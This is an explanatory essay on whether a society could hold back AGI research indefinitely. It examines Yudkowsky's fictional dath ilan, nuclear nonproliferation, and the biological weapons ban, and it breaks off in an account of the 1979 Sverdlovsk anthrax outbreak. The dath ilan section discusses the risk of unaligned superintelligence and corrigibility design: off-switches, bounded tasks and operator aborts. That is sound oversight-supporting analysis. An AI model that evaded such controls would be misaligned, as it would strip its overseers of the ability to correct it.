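# Whether a coordinated society could suppress AGI research indefinitely

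## What does dath ilan do about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many people who worry about AGI expect it to lead to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They worry because nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system would pursue what its makers intend. "Alignment" refers both to making it do so and to the research on how. If alignment takes longer to solve than AGI takes to build, the obvious response is to wait. But a society that waits has to keep everyone in it from building AGI until alignment is solved, which could take a very long time, and it is an open question whether any society could do that.

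Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written stories about dath ilan, a society that succeeds in suppressing AGI research. Dath ilan is a parallel Earth whose technology is about as advanced as ours, or slightly less, and whose people are much better at coordinating. A few generations before the stories take place, its leaders learned that AGI could destroy them. They have held back computing ever since, while a secret project works on alignment.

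Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan in an April Fools' Day post in 2014 and has since written hundreds of pages set there or about people from there. Most of it is glowfic, role-play fiction that several writers compose together. He signs his parts "Iarwain", and the Glowfic Wiki lists Alicorn, lintamande and Swimmer963 among his co-writers. He aims to write what fans call rational fiction, in which the author fixes a premise and then tries to write what he thinks would follow from it. The stories are therefore decent evidence of what Yudkowsky believes a well-coordinated civilization would do about AGI, but they are not evidence that a civilization could do it. Readers who asked him how dath ilan solves particular hard problems complained that he often answered only that its people are good at coordination, which just restates the premise.

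### The warning

In the central scene, the highest of the Keepers calls the Nine Legislators to a secret meeting. The Keepers are a highly trained order that handles dangerous knowledge and advises the world government. Shortly afterwards, she and the Nine summon the 324 Representatives to a closed emergency session. She tells them that the universe has turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that Civilization must turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

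Her plan is for dath ilan to slow some major technologies and halt others. Enforcing this will require electronic surveillance far more pervasive than anybody had previously considered allowing. Roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, including those not yet born, are to pretend to burn out or retire, then work in secret on a new project under maximum security. Yudkowsky doesn't define "smart", but if it meant the top 1% of a population of one billion, a fifth would be two million people.

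The Representatives have to approve the most intrusive policy in the legislature's history on trust. The highest Keeper says that she could explain the reasoning, but that doing so now would add a noticeable risk, because dath ilan has not yet built the means to stop the information from spreading.

The legislature does approve the plan, after the highest Keeper kills herself in a way that destroys her brain. Dath ilan freezes its dead for later revival, so she gives up any chance of coming back. One reader found the vote inconsistent with everything else about dath ilan, because its people learn as children not to reward behaviour they don't want to encourage, and a legislature that gives way to suicides will end up with suicidal leaders. The narration of the scene makes the same point. Another reader answered that the Representatives were so sure of a Keeper's sanity that her death could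 only mean the danger was very bad. If that reading is right, the plan passed because the Keepers had already earned extraordinary trust, and a society without such a body could not copy the procedure.

### What the restraint covers

Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that people could develop, for any reason and any length of time. Dath ilan's restraint is most visible in its computers. Slower chips limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). But AI can also become more capable through algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. This progress can continue even if chips don't improve, because it mostly takes people thinking about the problem. A government that wanted to hold back AGI would therefore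 have to address algorithmic research as well as chip production.

Dath ilan worries about ideas. At the level of technology the stories describe, the average citizen has never heard that AGI is possible, and nobody talks in public about superviruses or nanotechnology either. One character, Keltham, is puzzled in hindsight that he knows no standard speculations about superintelligent agents, since many people could have come up with them. When somebody proposes teaching ordinary children more computer science, the Keepers bet against it in the prediction markets that dath ilan uses to guide policy. The only reason they give is a forecast that people will later vote that it was a bad idea. A character remarks that what the Keepers bid against mostly doesn't get done, and that corrupt Keepers could steer Civilization in the same way.

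Schools teach many ideas that would be useful to an alignment researcher, but officially the lessons are about hypothetical aliens and economic dysfunction. Children learn the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. They also learn about Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a measure to become less accurate once someone optimizes hard for it.

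Dath ilan is selective in its restraint. It doesn't distrust technology in general, and it hasn't stopped growing. It has self-driving electric cars, which run in tunnels. In *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity*, a story set there, people travel to the Moon and to "Planet Four", though few ever do.

Dath ilan suppresses attempts to build AGI, but it still allows AGI research within a secret project. The project has a laboratory, the Basement of the World, where the research has gone on for generations. (In Ozy Brennan's *dark ilan*, a piece of fan fiction, a tenth of the people there arrived by working out the secret for themselves.) Dath ilan suppresses AGI research everywhere else.

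Yudkowsky's *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* describes the Basement's policy on building AI. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or switch it off. The researchers have not built even a limited AI to keep in reserve, on the principle that whoever builds a bomb has no right to be surprised when it goes off. They have worked out the theory so that they could build one quickly if the need arose. The design rules are all meant to keep such an AI limited. Its task is bounded in space, time and effort. It stops searching once it finds an adequate solution, because searching for the best one tends to push the world into an extreme state. It builds off-switches into its own machines and plans so that operators can abort those too, and it avoids modelling other minds in any detail. In a rushed job, the researchers would not try to give the system a general understanding of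 corrigibility, from which it could work out safety rules that its makers forgot. They think anyone who could build that and trust it should be building something much better than an emergency tool.

Dath ilan has a plan in case it can no longer wait, which makes its position somewhat stronger than a plain ban would. The plan also means that a great many people in one place hold the most dangerous knowledge in the world.

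### What makes it possible

*Dath Ilan* (Yudkowsky and Ravid, last updated 2024), a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, lists the features of this world. Those that bear on AGI are very different from anything on Earth.

Dath ilan has one global civilization, called Civilization, with one government, called Governance. The revised entry at the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, adds that its many cities have different kinds of local government. The population is one billion. The average IQ, in Earth's terms, is 143, after an unknown number of generations in which the government paid people with desirable traits to have more children. On Earth's usual scale, about one person in five hundred scores that high. If IQs in dath ilan vary as much as ours do, someone as far above its average as a 145 is above ours would score 188.

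Standard education includes training in rationality, and the Keepers undergo a much more rigorous version. They act as a counterweight to Governance, and scientists bring them dangerous ideas early. Dath ilan's counterpart to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction on Earth, took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers first and eventually told Governance. Citizens also rehearse overthrowing the government at a yearly festival, which at least shows that Yudkowsky has thought about how to restrain those in power.

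Dath ilan has also cut itself off from its past by putting away all the old books and mothballing all the old cities. Citizens who can't look up how fast computers used to improve will find it harder to notice that somebody has slowed that progress. Finally, dath ilan freezes nearly everyone who dies, in the hope of reviving them, so delaying AGI would lose fewer lives there than here.

It isn't clear which of these conditions matters most. Thomas Kwa, a reader who collected the passages on AGI from the stories, notes that dath ilan's prospects could come from its people's higher research ability or from its coordination, and he strongly suspects the coordination. Other readers doubt that intelligence would help much with restraint. One of them argued that people on Earth are stuck in roles that set them against each other, and that smarter people would play the same roles harder. A smarter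 drug regulator, for example, would face smarter drug companies. The reply was that many such traps persist only because most voters don't understand them, and that a public fluent in basic economics and game theory would have avoided them. Each view may be right about different problems. For AGI the first worry seems more serious, since a developer who understands the trap may still press on if he expects a rival to do so. If Kwa is right, though, that is good news for real societies, because they can improve their coordination much faster than they can raise their average IQ by 43 points.

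### The 2014 version and the later one

The dath ilan of Yudkowsky's original 2014 post differs from the one in the stories. In the post, an April Fools' joke, Yudkowsky claims to be an ordinary man from dath ilan who woke up in Yudkowsky's body, so he has no inside knowledge of its AGI policy. He recalls that computing technology stalled about ten years before he left, and that nobody discussed existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future for good. Having seen Earth, he is "reasonably certain" that his people could have built faster chips, and he infers that the "serious people" had decided on both the stall and the silence. The public did hear a surprising amount about the decision theory of agents that can modify themselves. He guesses that this was deliberate, so that as many people as possible would see the theory that the AI developers were relying on.

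Yudkowsky later rebuilt the setting around a new premise, that the median person in dath ilan is Eliezer Yudkowsky. The revised entry at the Alignment Forum calls the first version "later-retconned", meaning that the author changed the established facts after publication. The emergency session, its plan and the hidden history all come from the later stories. The ten-year stall comes from the 2014 version and the programme lasting generations comes from the revision, so it would be a mistake to add them together or to cite ten years as the length of dath ilan's restraint. The later version is the one worth testing, because it includes more mechanisms and because holding a technology back for generations is much harder than holding it back for a decade.

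### A condition and no date

"Stopping AI" can mean several things. A pause is meant to be temporary. A halt stops further development and sets no date for resuming. Indefinite suppression is restraint that a society actively maintains with no end date. It is permanent if the society intends never to build the technology, and conditional if the society intends to build it once some stated condition holds, however long that takes.

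Dath ilan plans to hold back computing only until it has solved alignment, and then to go ahead. In one passage, Yudkowsky describes the dath ilani as putting their creativity into not irreversibly losing even 1% of the value the future could hold, and no longer into preventing outright disaster. That standard is much stricter than "the AI doesn't kill us", and it presumably lengthens the wait.

A society that never wants AGI can forbid the whole subject, close the laboratories and let the expertise die out. Dath ilan can't, because to meet its condition it has to train new AGI researchers in every generation and show them everything that earlier researchers found. Each generation therefore has new people who could cause a breach, meaning any event in which someone develops the restrained technology despite the restraint. The advantage of a conditional ban is that it has to hold only until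 the research succeeds, whereas a permanent ban has to hold for as long as there are people. If the research never succeeds, the conditional ban has to hold for just as long.

### The 97% figure

In the story, dath ilan's long-range prediction markets, where Keepers may trade, put the chance of reviving its cryonically preserved people at 97%. Summaries often misreport this as its chance of solving alignment. A character explains that about a hundred people a year "die for real", while everyone else is preserved in the cold to await revival. The 97% is the final probability that the preserved people actually come back, after accounting for the risks of technical failure, political upheaval and losing the bodies. He thinks this is an absurdly high figure for a forecast about the distant future. It amounts to claiming that the Keepers could make thirty such statements and be wrong about once.

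Kwa infers the odds for alignment from the 97% chance of revival. If the dead come back only in a future where AGI has gone well, then the chance of AGI going well must be at least 97%. Kwa reports that Yudkowsky confirmed this implication in a private message.

Several readers still rejected the inference, and logically they have a point. Dath ilan might learn to revive the dead without ever building AGI. If it also never built a misaligned one, nearly all of the 97% could come from futures in which alignment stayed unsolved. Let *a* be the chance that dath ilan solves alignment, and *r* the chance that it revives its dead if it doesn't. Even if solving alignment made revival certain, the total chance of revival would be *a* + *r*(1 − *a*). For that to reach 0.97, *a* must be at least (0.97 − *r*)/(1 − *r*). This minimum is Kwa's 97% when *r* is zero, 94% when *r* is one half, and 70% when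 *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 0.97, the market price no longer implies any minimum for *a*. The inference therefore depends on whether people could repair and restart a frozen brain without help from a very capable AI. One reader thought the brain too complex for anyone to be 97% confident of that without assuming some strong form of AI, which would make *r* low and preserve most of the inference.

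A second objection was that most traders in the market don't know AGI is possible, so they can't be pricing the risk from it. The price is uninformed unless the Keepers can outbid everyone, in which case it is "a press statement from the keepers". Kwa replied that ordinary people may decline to trade against someone who knows more. The price would then be the Keepers' private estimate, which is roughly how the character in the story treats it.

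Yudkowsky can decide what is true in dath ilan, but not what is true in our own world, where, according to Kwa, he expects alignment to fail. The figure shows at most how much he thinks the fictional conditions would help.

### Three tests

Dath ilan's restraint works because its author says so. A real society would have to pass three tests that Yudkowsky could pass by stipulation.

Restraint has to reach everyone, because a single breach is enough to defeat it. Companies are always tempted to break it, since one that makes faster computers than its rivals will take their customers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi identifies three things that might prevent competition from pushing the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders. He finds it difficult to see how this could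 be prevented without at least one of them. Dath ilan has a world government, while Earth would have to build one or rely on something else.

The generation of Representatives who voted for the plan is gone. Whether it lasts depends on their successors, who must keep paying for the surveillance and the slow computers, most of them without knowing the reason. Each new generation also includes people clever enough to wonder about it.

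Someone has to judge when the condition for ending the suppression has been met. If they decide too early, dath ilan builds the dangerous AGI it was trying to avoid. If they never feel sure enough, the suppression becomes permanent without anyone having chosen that. In dath ilan, the Keepers and the researchers in the Basement make this judgement, and the billion people whose lives depend on it don't know there is a decision to make.

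## Why have so few states built nuclear weapons?

No government has tried to hold back a technology the way dath ilan does. The closest real example is the effort by states to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, which has gone much better than well-informed people expected.

In March 1963 four states had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. A reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world where as many as 25 nations had the weapons.

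By 1975 the actual number of states with nuclear weapons was six or seven, depending on whether India's explosion of a single device in 1974 counts as having a weapon. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel had secretly built some in the late 1960s. Today there are nine. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

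Kennedy attached a condition to his figures, which people often quote as a failed prediction. They applied "unless we are successful", by which he meant securing a test ban. He got a partial one in August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, and India tested its 1974 device underground. So the treaty can't be most of the reason so few states have built nuclear weapons.

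### How many states stopped?

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons program, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. The other 21 states never acquired any.

These totals are uncertain. Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programs instead of 17, and other lists include as many as 38 states that considered or began a program. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a journal issue on the subject, explain that researchers usually sort states by whether they explored, pursued, acquired or possessed the bomb. It is hard to decide where some states belong. A state where a committee wrote one secret paper might count as exploring, or might not count at all. An enrichment plant can produce fuel for a power station or material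 for a bomb, and a government may build one without having decided which it wants. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 but never had programs of their own, so they count as states that gave up weapons but not as states that abandoned programs.

By Bleek's count, ten of the 17 states that launched a nuclear weapons program (59%) acquired nuclear weapons. Not all of the other seven stopped by choice, since Iraq lost its program after losing a war. Most states that held back therefore did so earlier, while they were still considering a program.

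### Who gave up, and why

Sweden began studying the bomb in 1945. It had its own uranium and planned reactors that could produce both electricity and plutonium. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation led the opposition. The government put off a decision by allowing only "protective" research, officially meant for learning how to survive a nuclear attack. The armed forces then lost some of their enthusiasm because a bomb would take money from aircraft and ships. Sweden was officially neutral, but its planners privately expected American help against a Soviet attack, which made a Swedish bomb seem like an expensive duplicate of American protection. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and closed down the program.

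South Africa went much further, building six complete weapons and part of a seventh with uranium it had enriched itself. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* dates the arsenal to the 1980s and its dismantling to the 1990s. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the dismantling as Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the Cold War was ending. His government wanted to escape its isolation, and critics suspect that it also didn't want to hand a bomb to the Black majority government that was likely to follow. He told the public only in 1993, after the weapons were gone. South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up, and few governments will ever share its circumstances.

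Taiwan started its program after China's first test. It bought a research reactor from Canada and worked on separating plutonium from the fuel. The United States, on which Taiwan relied for its defence, pressed it to stop in the 1970s, but the work later resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at the institute involved and a CIA informant, left for the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. The United States put similar pressure on South Korea, which had begun its program in the early 1970s, when American troops were being withdrawn. President Park Chung-hee dropped a plan to buy a French plutonium plant after Washington put the alliance in question. The pressure could work without persuading either government that a bomb was a bad idea, because each needed American protection more.

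Argentina and Brazil had no such patron. Both had military governments and secret enrichment plants, and each suspected the other. Historians still disagree about whether either meant to build a bomb, which is one reason the counts differ. In the 1980s civilian presidents replaced the generals and began inviting each other to tour the secret plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency through which Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. This is unusually good verification (checking that the parties to an agreement comply), because each side's inspectors come from a country that has run similar plants and has strong reason to inspect carefully. The two countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only later, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

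Later events in two other states, Ukraine and Libya, make giving up nuclear weapons look riskier. Ukraine sent its Soviet warheads to Russia in the 1990s, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Libya gave up an early-stage program in 2003. Eight years later NATO aircraft bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Neither state gave up weapons it could have used at the time, since Moscow held the launch codes for Ukraine's missiles and Libya was years away from a weapon. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm today may not care much about those details, and North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

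### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is the right kind, uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry can't separate the two. Enrichment plants instead use their difference in weight, which is slightly more than 1%, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges that each raise the concentration of uranium-235 a little. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

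Both routes require large factories and specialised parts. The American wartime project spent more than four fifths of its money on producing fissile material, and only about 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs. Much of the design knowledge has since become public, but the material is still hard to get. This makes it a chokepoint, a scarce input that few actors supply, so that controlling it controls the technology. Kroenig (2009) tested this in *Importing the Bomb* with data on sensitive nuclear transfers, and found that such help from more advanced nuclear states is an important cause of the weapons' spread.

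The weakness of this chokepoint is that most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and the plant has to remove them. Ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 4%, contains 24. At 60% enrichment the ratio is below one, and at the 90% typical of weapons it is about one-ninth. A country that enriches uranium for its own power stations has therefore done most of the work towards a bomb without breaking any rule.

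### What the treaty asks for

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain between two classes of state. It defines nuclear powers as states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of all its nuclear material. In exchange, those members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member may leave on three months' notice. The treaty has 191 parties, more than almost any other arms agreement.

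The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much weaker at first. An Asterisk essay reprinted by Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". It had a 25-year term and no effective verification. France and China initially stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, several of which were working on weapons. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995.

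The treaty's members reward restraint partly by sharing civil nuclear skills that a state would also need to build a bomb, which may undermine that restraint. *Spreading Temptation* draws on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and finds that even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, makes a state more likely to pursue weapons and eventually to acquire them. Gartzke and Kroenig report a similar finding by Brown and Kaplow (2014) about technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a strong motive to ask for training and reactors.

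### How inspectors count uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that members don't divert material to weapons. Its basic method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors take the amount of material present at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end:

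material unaccounted for = (starting stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If measurements were perfect and nothing were stolen, the gap between the recorded and measured amounts of material would be zero. In practice there is always a gap, because material sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error. To judge whether a gap matters, IAEA inspectors use the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which they can't rule out that someone could make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). Some weapons specialists think these amounts are too high, because a skilled designer can make a bomb with less.

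Measurement error matters more at large plants. If a factory handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its books can be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even when no plutonium is missing. So the IAEA also seals containers, runs cameras and sends inspectors. These measures apply to material that a state has declared, so the accounts at one plant can balance perfectly even if the state has secretly built another.

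### Where restraint failed

Iraq secretly enriched uranium while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site and found the declared material accounted for. The enrichment took place in buildings Iraq hadn't declared, partly with an electromagnetic method that the Americans had used in the 1940s and that most experts considered obsolete. Inspectors learned the scale of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let them in. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared places, but states can choose whether to sign it.

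North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that samples didn't match what the country had said about its plutonium. Despite this discovery and a decade of threats and deals, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a weapon in 2006.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building weapons did not violate it, but each relied on foreign help to overcome the main obstacle, producing fissile material. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. France supplied Israel's reactor. Suppliers tightened their rules after India's test, but Khan was already working in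 the Netherlands by then.

### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Iran belongs to the NPT and says its program is peaceful. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its inspection agreement. According to the agency's November report, reproduced by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. A deal signed in Cairo that September would have brought them back, but Iran declared it void in November. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

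As of November 2026, nobody outside Iran can say where its enriched uranium is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* lists the missing stock as 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The first figure is a June 2025 estimate of material enriched up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, although Iran would probably enrich it further before trying to make a weapon.

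In the most recent quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran declared the plant in 2025, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began.

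None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. The IAEA says only that it can't rule out diversion, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The strikes set the program back by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be working. But inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, and outsiders can't monitor the smaller program that remains. It is too early to know whether the setback outweighs the loss of monitoring.

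The dispute also caused the treaty's latest review to fail. Members review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only if everyone agrees. They failed to adopt one in 2015, 2022, and May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes an important sticking point in the latest talks. The United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

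Daryl Kimball, who heads that association, told AP that verbal support for the treaty was strong but its foundations were "cracking" (*Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). Goodman takes a narrower view in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). He notes that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that reviews shouldn't focus on such issues. Goodman's reading fits the conferences better, because the treaty's obligations continue without a final document. Iran is harder to blame on bad procedure, because the next government considering a bomb will have noticed that North Korea left the treaty and kept its weapons, while Iran stayed in and was attacked.

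### Why do states abstain?

One argument for crediting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that only one state that joined as a non-nuclear member, North Korea, has gone on to build a bomb. Membership makes cheating more expensive, because a state has to build secret facilities alongside the ones it shows inspectors. It also reassures neighbours, who might otherwise start their own programs out of fear.

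But states choose whether to join the treaty. Those that most wanted a bomb stayed out, and many that joined had never wanted one. Sweden had largely decided against a bomb before it signed, and Argentina and Brazil were among the last to sign. One would therefore expect a near-perfect record among members even if the treaty did nothing. It probably has some effect, since Iraq went to the trouble of hiding its weapons program, but membership figures alone can't show how much.

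Scheinman (2021) thinks security considerations best explain why a handful of states did build nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel had fought several wars with their neighbours, India wanted to balance China and keep Pakistan in check, and North Korea presumably feared attack. If fear leads states to build weapons, having a strong ally should make them less likely to do so, and Gartzke and Kroenig cite evidence that security guarantees do reduce the incentive. Taiwan and South Korea fit this pattern well, but Britain and France built or kept weapons despite having an American guarantee through NATO.

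The balance of power may explain some of the exceptions. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, classify potential nuclear states by how serious a threat they face, how strong they are compared with their adversaries, and how much protection an ally gives them. Relative strength matters because a program takes years, and a much stronger enemy can destroy it before it is finished. A state can therefore face a serious threat and still not get a bomb. This happened to Iraq and Iran, so neither is an example of voluntary restraint.

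Domestic politics best explains the cases that security explains poorly. Argentina and Brazil stopped their programs after civilians replaced generals, although neither country had gained an ally. South Africa stopped under a new president who was trying to end his country's isolation. Sweden's governing party couldn't agree on whether to build a bomb. Governments that depend on foreign trade and loans have more to lose from sanctions, and scientists and officers who want a bomb still have to beat rivals who want the same money. However, domestic politics can be used to explain almost any outcome afterwards, and it is much harder to predict which change of government will end a program.

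These explanations are largely compatible because they apply at different stages. Fear makes a government consider the bomb, though an ally may ease that fear. Domestic politics affects whether the government goes ahead. Because fissile material is scarce, other states then have years to notice and object, and the treaty gives them an agreed rule to object under. Security seems to matter most for which states start, and the scarcity of material for how long they take. If the material had been easy to make, inspectors would have had little to inspect under the treaty, and allies would have had little time to act.

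### The states that kept their weapons

The states that have enforced this restraint on others haven't accepted it for themselves. Geo News reports that the world had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian. For decades those two countries at least limited their largest weapons by treaty. The last treaty, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. It also let each side inspect the other. It expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

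Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. By October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* found that, for the first time since the 1970s, there were no formal arms control treaties, no unspoken understandings and no talks on new agreements. Russia had offered to keep the old limits for a while, but the United States wasn't interested because it wants to include China, which is expanding its arsenal. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and it wants them to make deep cuts first.

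Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised to hold dialogues on reducing nuclear risks but did not agree on any limits, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Trump said there, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

The nuclear record is therefore about slowing the spread of a weapon that already existed. A few physicists tried to keep fission research secret in 1939 and 1940, but the United States had a bomb by 1945. Having nine nuclear states instead of Kennedy's 25 counts as a success, even though India has exploded its first device and three other states have built their first weapons since the treaty took effect. Dath ilan's aim is for no state to build AGI before alignment is solved. The nuclear effort fails that standard because the first bomb was built before efforts to limit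 its spread began.

Another problem with using this record as a model for suppressing AGI research is that much of the abstention is explained by security guarantees from states that kept nuclear weapons. South Korea gave up its program but still relies on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack, as do Japan and most of NATO.

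## Did the ban on biological weapons hold?

Governments agreed to ban all biological weapons permanently, with the same rule for every member. This is closer to what dath ilan does than the nuclear treaty, which let five states keep their bombs.

### Why the United States gave them up

A biological weapon spreads a living organism, such as the anthrax bacterium, or a toxin that an organism produces. The United States had been developing such weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stock and limit its research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins three months later.

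Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they can't stop an advancing army, and wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that if anybody used germs on Americans, he would answer with nuclear weapons.

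American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that biological weapons would work, and that a single aircraft could spread an infectious cloud over thousands of square kilometres. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, thought this was a reason to give them up. Germs are cheap, he reasoned, so a proven germ weapon would give poorer countries a way to threaten American cities while adding almost nothing to what the United States could already do. Giving up biological weapons was therefore much easier than giving up AGI would be, since the companies and governments pursuing AGI expect it to be enormously useful.

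### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Legality therefore depends largely on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a flask of anthrax to test vaccines but not to design bombs.

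The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreigners inspect its military sites, and the United States, which had already decided to disarm whatever others did, thought a cheater would gain little. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

### Biopreparat

Around the time Nixon ended the American program, the Soviet government decided to build a much bigger one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) connects the decision to new biotechnology, especially recombinant DNA, which lets scientists move genes from one organism to another. Soviet scientists later engineered germs that could survive antibiotics, heat and cold.

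Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, and did make some. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. Some of these belonged to Biopreparat and others to the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), the 15th Directorate, a small group on the General Staff, ran the military part.

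The best-known staff figures come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who left for the United States in 1992. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat made up over half of the program. That would put the program's total staff below about 64,000, though Issues in Science and Technology cites a higher estimate of his, about 70,000. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) repeats a Pentagon judgement that the Soviet program was the largest offensive biological program in the world, and the Soviet Union built most of it after signing the ban.

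Alibek wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their program better. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to show them otherwise.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million that is now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. In 1988, Soviet doctors who had treated the outbreak gave American scientists figures to support this. They described 79 intestinal infections, which killed 64 people, and 17 skin infections, which killed nobody.

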